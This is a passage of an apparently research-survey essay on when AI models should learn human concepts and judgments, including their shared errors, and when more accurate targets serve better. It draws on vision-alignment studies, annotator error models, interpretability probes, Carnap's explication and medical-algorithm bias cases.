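THINGS answers are about what an object is, which helps little with counting. But AligNet's students improved on many tasks after learning from these answers through a teacher. Human judgments seem to help when people attended to the features the new task requires. The amount of training also mattered. On the clothing search, networks improved quickly with a little training on NIGHTS and got worse after about 1,000 steps, though they remained better than the original networks. We would roughly expect this if more training gives human answers more weight.

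More recent results are also mixed. Garcia and Isik found that tuning video networks on judgments of social scenes did not reduce their ability to recognise actions. By contrast, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that tuning a network on recordings of brain activity raised its similarity to the brain from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its task accuracy from 0.783 to 0.769. Four other networks changed in the same directions.

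A model can acquire a human pattern of errors without seeing any human answers, as the depth networks described earlier did. In *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used a task that involves finding the odd one out among six four-sided shapes, five of the same type and one with a corner out of place. People find the odd shape most easily among squares and make more errors as the shapes become less regular, but baboons don't show this pattern. The researchers trained a network to treat shapes as similar if they shared properties such as parallel sides and right angles. Its errors then rose with irregularity as people's do, with a correlation of 0.88.

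Another copy of the network learned through SimCLR, a standard method that trains a network to treat altered versions of a picture as the same. This copy did not show the human pattern, and it was much more accurate than both people and the human-like network. Marjieh and colleagues point out that SimCLR suited this test unusually well, because the five matching shapes differed only in size and rotation, and the network had trained on rotated and cropped pictures. On two other tests, recognising geometric constructions and sorting pictures at several levels of a hierarchy, the human-like network was the most accurate of those they compared.

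*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between training on human answers and training on correct ones. Hou trained four small vision-language models to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, dog and truck. One version of each model learned from soft labels based on people's answers, and the other learned from the correct labels for the same pictures. Hou held out each of three picture types in turn for testing and did each training run three times, which gave 36 comparisons.

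Of the 36 comparisons, training on the correct labels gave reliably higher accuracy in 22 and training on human answers did in 2. The other 12 showed no reliable difference. The versions trained on human answers were better at predicting which wrong answers people would give. This advantage depended on what people had said about each picture. Two of the models also learned from answers that Hou had shuffled among pictures of the same category, and these versions predicted people's choices less well in all 18 comparisons.

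When Hou tested the models on another experiment with new pictures and participants, the versions trained on correct labels usually predicted people's answers better overall. But when a person made a mistake, the versions trained on human answers chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. Part of that difference could arise because a less accurate model makes more mistakes and so has more chances to match a person's. The mistakes were failures of recognition, such as taking a blurred bear for a dog, rather than conceptual errors.

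Hou's result seems to contradict the earlier finding that soft labels raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a percentage point. The bias and noise model may explain how both could be right. The CIFAR-10 pictures had about 51 answers each, most people named them correctly, and the networks were trained from scratch. Hou's pictures averaged fewer than five answers each, many were hard for people to recognise, and the models had already learned a lot about images. Hou's human answers were therefore less reliable, and the models had less to gain from them. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is untested.

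### Why comparing raters with each other is not enough

The right weight depends on people's bias, so it would help to estimate that bias from their answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that seems like it could do this, since it estimates each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers.

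Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain how it works. Let π(k) be the share of items that truly belong to category *k*, and let θⱼ(k, y) be the probability that person *j* gives the label *y* to an item of category *k*. If three people label an item y₁, y₂ and y₃, the probability that it belongs to category *k* is proportional to:

π(k) · θ₁(k, y₁) · θ₂(k, y₂) · θ₃(k, y₃)

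In one example, 20 per cent of items belong to category 1 and 80 per cent to category 2. Two people label an item 1, and a third labels it 2. Multiplying each category's share by the chance that each person would give their label to an item in that category gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. The item therefore has an 89 per cent chance of belonging to category 2, although two of the three people chose category 1. The third person's vote counts for more because that person makes fewer mistakes.

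The method finds the error rates by starting with a guess at the true labels, often the majority's answers. It estimates how often each rater's answers differ from those labels, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The method can identify careless raters, and it can make good use of a biased rater's answers as long as the others don't share the bias.

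Comparing people's labels can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose ten people label 100 pictures, of which 60 show plants, 30 animals and 10 fungi, and all ten people call the fungi plants. One explanation for their answers is that there are 70 plants and nobody made a mistake. Another is that there are 60 plants and 10 fungi, and everyone always mistakes fungi for plants. The chance that a picture gets ten "plant" labels is 0.7 under the first explanation and 0.6 + 0.1, also 0.7, under the second. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, so no analysis of the answers alone can show which is right.

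Even if one of the ten people is a mycologist who labels all the fungi correctly, the answers fit two explanations equally well. Either the other nine are wrong about fungi, or the mycologist mislabels one plant in seven. If the method starts from the majority's answers, it will rate the mycologist as the least reliable person in the group.

With two mycologists, the answers provide some evidence. If each independently mislabelled a seventh of the plants, they would both make the mistake on only one or two pictures, not on the same ten. The ten pictures must therefore have something in common, but the answers don't show whether the experts noticed a real difference or share a mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter write that if too many people give wrong answers on purpose, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". The same problem arises when people are honestly wrong in the same way.

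The underlying problem is that the method assumes people make their mistakes independently once the true category is fixed. Medical researchers make the same assumption when they compare several imperfect tests for a disease. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) examines this assumption for schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection. If two tests work on a similar principle, both may give a false positive for someone with a different condition. The model then counts their agreement as evidence that both are right and overestimates their accuracy.

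Statisticians have built models that allow tests to err together, but with ten or fewer tests, the form of the dependence is typically very hard to identify. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, researchers should ideally specify that form in advance, based on what they know about how the tests work. Researchers are still evaluating methods for cases where nobody knows which tests err together, including in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026).

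The same weakness affects checks on whether an AI can replace human raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes one such check and acknowledges that shared errors limit every test that uses human answers as its reference. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method that, as new judgments come in, continues to allow for agreement to come from either correct labels or shared bias.

Researchers can decide between the explanations if they know the correct answers for some of the items. Koukounari and colleagues conclude that researchers need a definitive diagnosis for some patients, especially when the disease is rare. In the example of the ten raters, biologists could use DNA to determine the lineage of a few dozen organisms. If the raters had labelled all the known fungi "plant", the method could estimate that mistake like any other. The known items should be chosen to include fungi, because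 20 pictures drawn at random from a large collection in which a tenth show fungi have a 12 per cent chance of including none.

Known answers help even more when the judgments are amounts. In the lamp post example, measuring 20 distances and comparing them with the average of nine people's answers would give a close estimate of the one-metre bias. Subtracting that estimate from the other answers would lower their expected squared error from 2 to about 1.05. This works only if the bias is the same for the measured and unmeasured distances, so a correction based on nearby lamp posts might not work for distant ones.

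The correction is less powerful for categories. Once the developers know that everyone labels fungi as plants, they can work out that about one in seven of the pictures labelled "plant" shows a fungus. But they can't identify those pictures from the labels, so they need another source, such as an expert or a model that did not learn from the same people.

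## When human concepts are the right target

Correcting what people say about fungi makes sense if a model is going to do biology. For other jobs, developers should leave people's answers uncorrected because the model needs the concept people actually have. How people use some words determines what those words cover. A model also has to know what a speaker means, since people describe what they want in their own concepts, and people have to be able to understand the model.

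The same objection applies to each of these arguments, which is that a model can understand a concept without reasoning with it. A model represents a concept if it holds enough information to tell what people would include in it, and relies on the concept if it uses it to make its own predictions. A biology teacher knows that many pupils will call a mushroom a plant, but still classifies mushrooms correctly as fungi. A model that only represents the pupils' concept can also classify them correctly, but one that relies on it will repeat the pupils' mistake.

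### Categories that people define by using them

No measurement could show that nearly everyone in a community is wrong about which remarks are rude, because "rude" describes how remarks strike the people there. "Furniture" is similar. A model that relies on these concepts has no human error to inherit, so the objection to matching human concepts is weak in these cases.

But the argument applies to fewer words than it seems to. One person can misjudge a remark by mishearing it or not knowing the local custom, and one community's shared judgment is not a standard for another. Many words also depend on both convention and fact. Whether mixing two cleaning products is "harmful" depends on what people count as harm and on whether the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. A model trained on people's ratings of harmfulness learns their standards along with their mistakes about chemistry.

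### Knowing what a speaker means

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for words that language models act on differently than people expect. For each word, such as "enthusiastic", they estimated what change to the model's input would have the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. If the changes for two words are nearly the same, the model treats the words as near-synonyms. Three people then answered a question about each suspicious pair, such as whether a request for enthusiasm should make a text more dishonest, and the researchers kept only unanimous answers.

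Finally, they had the models write with and without each word, and GPT-4 compared the results. When they asked Llama 3 8B for an enthusiastic text, it came out more dishonest 97 per cent of the time. On average, the side effects the method predicted for this model appeared in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent for pairs chosen only because people found them unexpected. Some of the "dishonesty" may be hype. In one example, the model writes of "mind-boggling" findings from a space telescope and hints at life on Mars. The models are also small and now old. But the standard was the right one, since "enthusiastic" has no better definition than the one people use.

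Suppose someone tells a household robot to water the plants on the balcony, and counts a box of oyster mushrooms among them. If the robot classifies plants by lineage and skips the mushrooms, it has misunderstood the request. It needs its owner's concept to work out what to water. But if it also uses that concept to decide how to look after the mushrooms, it may move them into full sun, because plants need light. It needs a biologist's concept to work out how to care for them.

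*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should understand the world through the same concepts as people, and that this has to come before any attempt to share values. Part of its case is that using words correctly is little evidence of having the same concepts. In a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and nothing the speaker does will settle which. A chatbot's fluent English likewise doesn't settle which concepts it has.

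Their examples of failure are serious. One image classifier learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because, as they describe it, it had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. But in both cases the human concept was also more accurate, so these examples don't show that a model should keep a human concept when a better one is available.

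Another of their examples fits that case better. A young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a wide one, and believes the tall glass holds more. Rane and colleagues point out that the child and an adult may struggle to agree on a fair share. The adult can solve this by foreseeing the complaint and using two identical glasses, without adopting the child's idea of quantity.

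### Repairing a mismatch during the work

People who work together rarely have identical concepts, and they sort out the differences that matter as they go. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) propose a way to do this with AI. Their main example is a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable readings. If the requester only says "less childish", the AI may change the colours when the problem was the amount of text.

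They describe each side's reading as a frame, which lists the attributes that matter (colour, text density), the preferred values, how the attributes depend on each other, the limits and the priorities. A collaborator can then repair a mismatch in three ways:

- adding information about the situation, such as that children will see the poster from across a school hallway
- changing how the other side thinks about the task, for instance by comparing the poster to a children's museum instead of a birthday party
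- editing the frame directly, for instance by putting readability above novelty.

The repair is finished when the remaining differences between the two frames no longer matter for the task. Subramonyam and colleagues support the proposal with cognitive theory and worked examples, which show how the steps fit together but not how much effort they would save. They also don't assume that the frame an AI displays accurately reflects its internal state. The method therefore only needs a model that can represent the requester's concept and act on it for this poster, even if the model doesn't generally use that concept for posters.

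### Values in people's own terms

People want things as they understand them. The essay *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person may rank it as highly as a world without one, despite caring a great deal about the difference. According to a shorter account, *the pointers problem distilled*, an AI that optimises such rankings pursues people's estimates of what they value, so it ignores suffering that nobody can see. To do better, the AI has to work out what people think they are choosing between.

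Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn this into a formal model. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers what they want. If ζ is the person's path and R is the reward they attach to each goal, Bayes' rule gives:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To calculate P(ζ | R), the standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct map of what leads where. But people simplify. Rane and colleagues therefore add a second unknown, T̃, the map that the person actually plans with, and infer both together:

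P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Buildings surround the bakery, and she doesn't know that some are unlocked and she could cut through them, so she goes to the restaurant. The researchers simulated this on three grids, each with two goals and square blocks as buildings. Some blocks had a light-coloured notch that a walker could pass through. Only one grid had a route to the bakery that didn't use a notch, so a simulated Alice who ignored notches went to the bakery once and to the restaurant twice.

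To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose Alice picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time when both places seem reachable, and always goes to the restaurant when it is the only one that seems reachable. The table gives the probability of her three trips under each explanation.

| | Prefers the bakery | Prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the notches | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
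| Doesn't know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that she knows about the notches uses only the top row and concludes with 90 per cent confidence (0.081 / 0.09) that she prefers the restaurant. If the observer instead starts with all four explanations equally likely, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 83 per cent (0.909 / 1.09). The standard observer in the simulation was also confident and wrong, while the observer that also inferred the map reached the right answer.

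The researchers also derive a limit on how much worse an observer could do at the real task by ignoring the person's map:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

Here d is the largest difference between the true map's predictions and the simplified map's, R_max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The limit is 2 × R_max × d when γ is 0.5 and 90 × R_max × d when γ is 0.9. Small misunderstandings can therefore do a lot of harm in long tasks, though the limit describes only the worst case.

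A hundred people watched the same simulated walks. In the difficult case, 70 per cent correctly inferred that the walker preferred the goal visited less often, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier cases. Their judgments correlated 0.97 with the observer that inferred the map and 0.76 with the standard one, but these correlations are based on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, which gave away much of the answer.

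The model is good evidence that an AI must represent people's concepts to learn what they want, but it also illustrates why the AI need not rely on those concepts itself. The successful observer has both the correct map and Alice's map. If it planned its own routes with hers, it would never find the way to the bakery, and couldn't tell her that the building is open. Rane and colleagues give real cases with the same structure, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and an adviser who didn't know either couldn't help them.

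We can't make this distinction from a record of preferences alone, because it shows what Alice chose but not what she thought her options were. Much current research depends on such records. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and instead rely heavily on preferences.

### Translating between two sets of concepts

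If an AI reasons with better concepts than its user's, it has to translate the user's values into those concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a way to do this for an agent that replaces its model of the world. If U assigns a value to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state in the new model to one in the old, then the value of a new state x is U(φ(x)). φ is chosen so that the two models predict the effects of actions as similarly as possible.

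On the balcony, φ would map both ferns and mushrooms to "plant". The robot could predict from biology that full sun will dry out the mushrooms, translate this as "some of the plants died", and see that its owner would object. It would make all its predictions with the accurate concepts and use its owner's concepts only to evaluate the outcomes.

Translation doesn't always settle what a person wants. An owner who learns that mushrooms aren't plants may or may not still want them on the balcony, and φ can't determine which. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's concepts are a function of another's. But the theorem concerns agents that make the same predictions about what they observe, and someone with a mistaken concept will predict some things differently. The theorem is therefore least helpful for conceptual errors.

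### An experiment on learning values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether models learn people's values faster if they judge similarity as people do. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, and another two hundred rated them from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty.

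The researchers took similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating as its reward. It estimated the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose stealing the quarter has earned 10 and paying for a coffee has earned 80. If refusing to pay a taxi driver is scored as 80 per cent similar to stealing and 20 per cent similar to buying coffee, the program estimates its rating at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24 and avoids it. If the word "pay" shifts the similarities to 30 and 70 per cent, the estimate rises to 59 and the program may try it.

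After learning on 25 actions, the program had to choose among the other 25. For nine of the ten scales, it chose more highly rated actions when its similarity scores came from a more human-like model, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.63. A more human-like model gave no benefit on the tenth scale, difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people differ too much in what they consider difficult.

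The results were less clear while the program was still learning. On four scales, including morality, the more human-like models led to slightly more choices rated below 50. According to the paper, most of these fell just under the cut-off, and severely bad choices were rarer.

A control experiment replaced the human similarity judgments with a measure of how similar the descriptions were in length. On morality, the program made 594 bad choices in 1,000 with this measure, compared with 38 when it used people's judgments. When the reward was the length of the description, the length-based version did better while learning, averaging 80 points against 70.

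The main experiment used human opinion as its target, so it couldn't show whether copying human mistakes does harm. The program had only one set of similarities to use for everything, so it had to rely on the concepts it was given. A model with more than one way to compare actions could choose between them. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. When the researchers let nine chatbots pick actions directly, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral choices, and the correlation between likeness to people and reward was only 0.10.

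### Models that people can read

People who oversee a model need to know what it is responding to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how easily people can work this out for six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled pictures, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) from captions or from pictures alone. The researchers split each network's internal activity into features, each meant to respond to one kind of thing, such as wheels. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked. They then either clicked where they thought it would respond in a new picture or described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

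On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for the larger of the two networks trained on labels, and between 71 and 80 for the other four, which were the same size. People felt most confident describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks, so confidence is a poor sign that someone has understood a network.

The table shows how closely the click scores followed other properties of the networks.

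| Property of the network | Correlation with click scores |
|---|---|
| Features respond to small, definite regions | 0.91 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories (THINGS) | 0.84 |
| Agreement with people on broad categories (Levels) | 0.71 |
| Agreement with people on fine visual similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 |

Only the top two correlations are statistically significant. With six networks, a correlation has to be around 0.8 or higher to be significant, so the results don't rule out that more accurate networks are harder to read. The study also only observed existing networks, so the ones trained on labels may be readable because people chose the labels, or for some other reason.

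These results give some support to training models on broad human categories. But the best predictor of a network's readability was whether its features respond to small regions, which has nothing to do with human categories. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored 80, compared with 71 for DINOv2. Developers might therefore be able to make a network easier to read without teaching it human errors such as grouping mushrooms with plants.

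The reply that a model could reason with accurate concepts and explain itself in familiar ones, as doctors do with patients, is less convincing for readability than for instructions and values. An overseer wants to know why the model did something, and a familiar concept can't explain that if the model represents it but doesn't use it. Readability is therefore the best of the four arguments for having a model rely on human concepts, errors included. But the errors are worth accepting only if the model's users can't learn the better concept instead.

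### Testing whether a model relies on a concept

Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can identify from these numbers which organisms people call plants, the network represents that category in some form. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the category.

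A removal test comes closer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that carries a concept, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. If h is the list of numbers for an item and u is a direction of length 1, removal gives:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along u = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that how well a probe could read a concept did not necessarily match how much the task depended on it.

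Newer work has found the same gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent which broader category a concept belongs to. Probes could recover this from all four, but in Qwen3 14B, editing the relevant directions often had little effect on the words it predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the patches showing the objects, but changing those patches didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, changing the patches did change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. A probe can therefore find a human mistake that doesn't affect the model's output, and can also miss a mistake that does.

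Researchers could test for the mushroom error by asking a network which picture people would reject and, separately, which two organisms share the most recent ancestor, then removing the direction for the human category "plant" and asking again. If only the answers about people changed, the network would seem to represent the human concept without relying on it for biology. If its answers about ancestry became more accurate, the human concept had been causing mistakes. For comparison, researchers could remove a random direction instead, to see how much the answers change when any direction is removed.

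Behaviour can also give a hint. In Watanabe's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could usually report how an illusion looks to people but almost never made the mistake itself.

Fitting an embedding to human similarity judgments makes this separation harder, because everything the network does afterwards uses the adjusted embedding. Developers who only need a model to predict what people think could leave the embedding as it is and train a separate output on the human answers. That wouldn't remove any errors the network already had, but it would keep new ones out of its other predictions. The robot on the balcony could use the separate output to predict what its owner wants watered, but not where mushrooms grow best.

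## When more accurate concepts are the right target

For predictions such as where mushrooms grow best, developers can train a model on a more accurate concept than the everyday one. But they need a way to tell which concept is more accurate, and both an expert's grade and a measured cost have turned out to be poor guides.

### Replacing "fish"

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described explication, a method of replacing a somewhat vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday concept once included whales, and zoologists narrowed it to exclude them. Whales breathe air and feed their young on milk, so more generalizations about breathing and reproduction are true of the narrower group than of everything people once called fish.

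According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- similarity: it keeps the intended uses of the old concept, though it may classify even some clear cases differently
- exactness: clear rules govern its use
- fruitfulness: it supports general laws or connects to theories that already work
- simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the rest, the simplest is best.

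Carnap's own replacements often used logic or mathematics, but Brun (2016) notes that he didn't consider formal methods a general feature of explication.

Before replacing a concept, one has to say which use of the word is at issue. For example, Carnap distinguished two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. They might mean that E makes H probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold, or only that E makes H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Carnap himself mixed them up in parts of the first edition of his book.

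The criteria also apply to training labels. Suppose developers are building an app that predicts from a photograph whether a weedkiller that blocks photosynthesis will kill something growing in a lawn. They plan to train it on the label "plant", which they could define in at least three ways. The ghost pipe in the table is a white woodland flower that gets its food from fungi instead of photosynthesis.

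| Meaning of "plant" | Fern | Mushroom | Ghost pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people call a plant | Yes | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Descended from the first land plants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lives by photosynthesis | Yes | No | No |
| *Can the weedkiller work?* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* |

All three definitions are similar enough to the everyday concept, since they agree on grass, ferns and oaks. The definitions by descent and by photosynthesis are more exact, because laboratory tests can settle doubtful cases. Descent is probably the more fruitful of the two in general, because it lets biologists infer shared enzymes, cell structures and many other traits. But photosynthesis is more fruitful for this app, because it predicts what the weedkiller will do. It is also simpler, because applying it doesn't require reconstructing a family tree.

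Carnap therefore held that no replacement is *the* correct one. Different replacements for the same concept can coexist, and a later one can improve on an earlier one. This has happened with "fish" too. Lungfish are more closely related to people than to trout, so no group based strictly on descent can include all fish but exclude people. The choice of definition still isn't arbitrary, because once the developers have said what they want to predict, they can measure which definition predicts it best.

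### Does a new concept change the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem. Someone who wonders what we ordinarily mean by "true" may learn little from a technical definition that gives the word a different meaning. Carnap replied that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear when stated precisely. Maher, who defends explication, finds this reply inadequate and offers a different one. Pinder, in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, argues that the usual short version of the objection is unfair to Strawson.

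Carnap's reply doesn't help the developers much, because a gardener with mushrooms in the lawn isn't confused about language. A more useful reply is to restate the question without the disputed word. "Will this weedkiller kill what is growing in my lawn?" doesn't mention plants, so an app that uses a better concept to answer it is still answering the gardener's question. But "Is this remark rude?" can't be restated without "rude", and an app that replaced the word with a measurable quantity such as loudness would be answering a different question.

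Many professional judgments are somewhere in between. When a doctor asks how badly arthritis has damaged a knee, the answer could be the grade an experienced radiologist would give or a measure of whatever in the knee causes pain.

### A target other than the radiologist's grade

In 2021, Pierson and colleagues compared those two answers in a study of knee osteoarthritis, the main case in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*. Radiologists grade the disease on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients, even when their knees have the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

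The researchers used X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 patients. They trained a network on 25,049 observations, each covering one knee at one time, and tested it on 11,320 more from patients it had never seen. Its main task was to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. Training minimised:

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the reported pain score, and Ŷ is the network's prediction. The Cs are 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, and λ sets their weight. The network therefore also learned from the radiologists, but the researchers chose its settings by how well it predicted pain.

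To see how much of the difference between groups each measure could explain, they fitted:

pain = a + b · group + c · severity

Here b is the gap in pain that remains between patients with the same severity score. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' before the researchers adjusted for severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The table also shows the results for patients with lower incomes and for those without a college degree.

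| Gap in pain by | Size in points | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

Reported pain is a human judgment too, so the researchers only swapped one group of judges for another. But a radiologist infers damage from a picture, while a patient reports what the knee feels like, and there is hardly a better criterion for pain than the patient's report. Patients may still use the scale differently, and stress or low mood may raise their scores. Stress at home doesn't show up on an X-ray, however, and according to slides on the study from the National Academies, if pain can be predicted from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee.

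That answer would fail if the network had learned to recognise which group a patient belonged to and then predicted more pain for the whole group. But the network still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for race, and it did better than the grade within racial groups. Perhaps stronger evidence comes from a network trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The advantage of diverse training may come partly from recognising groups and partly from detecting kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients.

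The network is a weak guide for an individual patient. It explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it responds to. In a simulation, using its score instead of the grade to decide who might be eligible for a knee replacement raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 per cent. The study didn't test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

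### A measured outcome can be the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly it can go when developers prefer an outcome to an expert's opinion, though the knee study might suggest that they always should. The paper examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year. This one predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

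The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, probably because they had less access to care, trusted it less, or were treated differently by doctors.

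Better cost predictions wouldn't have helped. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work to see them and costs $7,200. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar will rank the patient who sees specialists as needier, although the two are equally ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

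| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. The differences in accuracy were modest, but the share of Black patients almost doubled. A developer who compared the models only by how accurately they predicted costs would have chosen the one that was worst at finding illness.

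The better target, the number of chronic conditions, still depended partly on human judgment because it came from doctors' diagnoses. Cost is more exact but less useful for deciding who needs care. The diagnoses could also have been biased if patients with little access to care had illnesses that nobody had recorded. That would have hidden illness among Black patients, so the real gap may be larger. Tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

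The study doesn't show that doctors' overall judgment would have been a good target. Doctors could overrule the software for many patients, and 19.2 per cent of the people who ended up in the programme were Black. Within each band of scores, picking patients at random would have made that figure 18.3 per cent, and picking those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 per cent. However, the doctors had seen the software's output, so the study doesn't test what they would have decided without it.

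The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this measure of bias by 84 per cent.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) treat the case as an example of a general problem, in which developers train on a proxy because nobody has observed the thing they care about. They also examine how telling a model which group a person belongs to affects fairness, measured against both the proxy and the real target. Extra information that improves the fit to a bad target can make decisions worse. In the health case, a model that knew patients' race could predict costs more accurately by scoring Black patients below equally ill White ones.

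### Chess concepts that people lacked

In medicine, the developers chose among targets that people had already thought of. A model may also form useful concepts that nobody has. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Winning is an external criterion because it doesn't depend on what people think of a move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers still found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the concepts that people don't share.

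They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers. At each position, AlphaZero compares possible continuations and picks one. If z⁺ is the list of internal numbers along the continuation it picked and z⁻ the list along a worse one, the researchers looked for a *v* that satisfies:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

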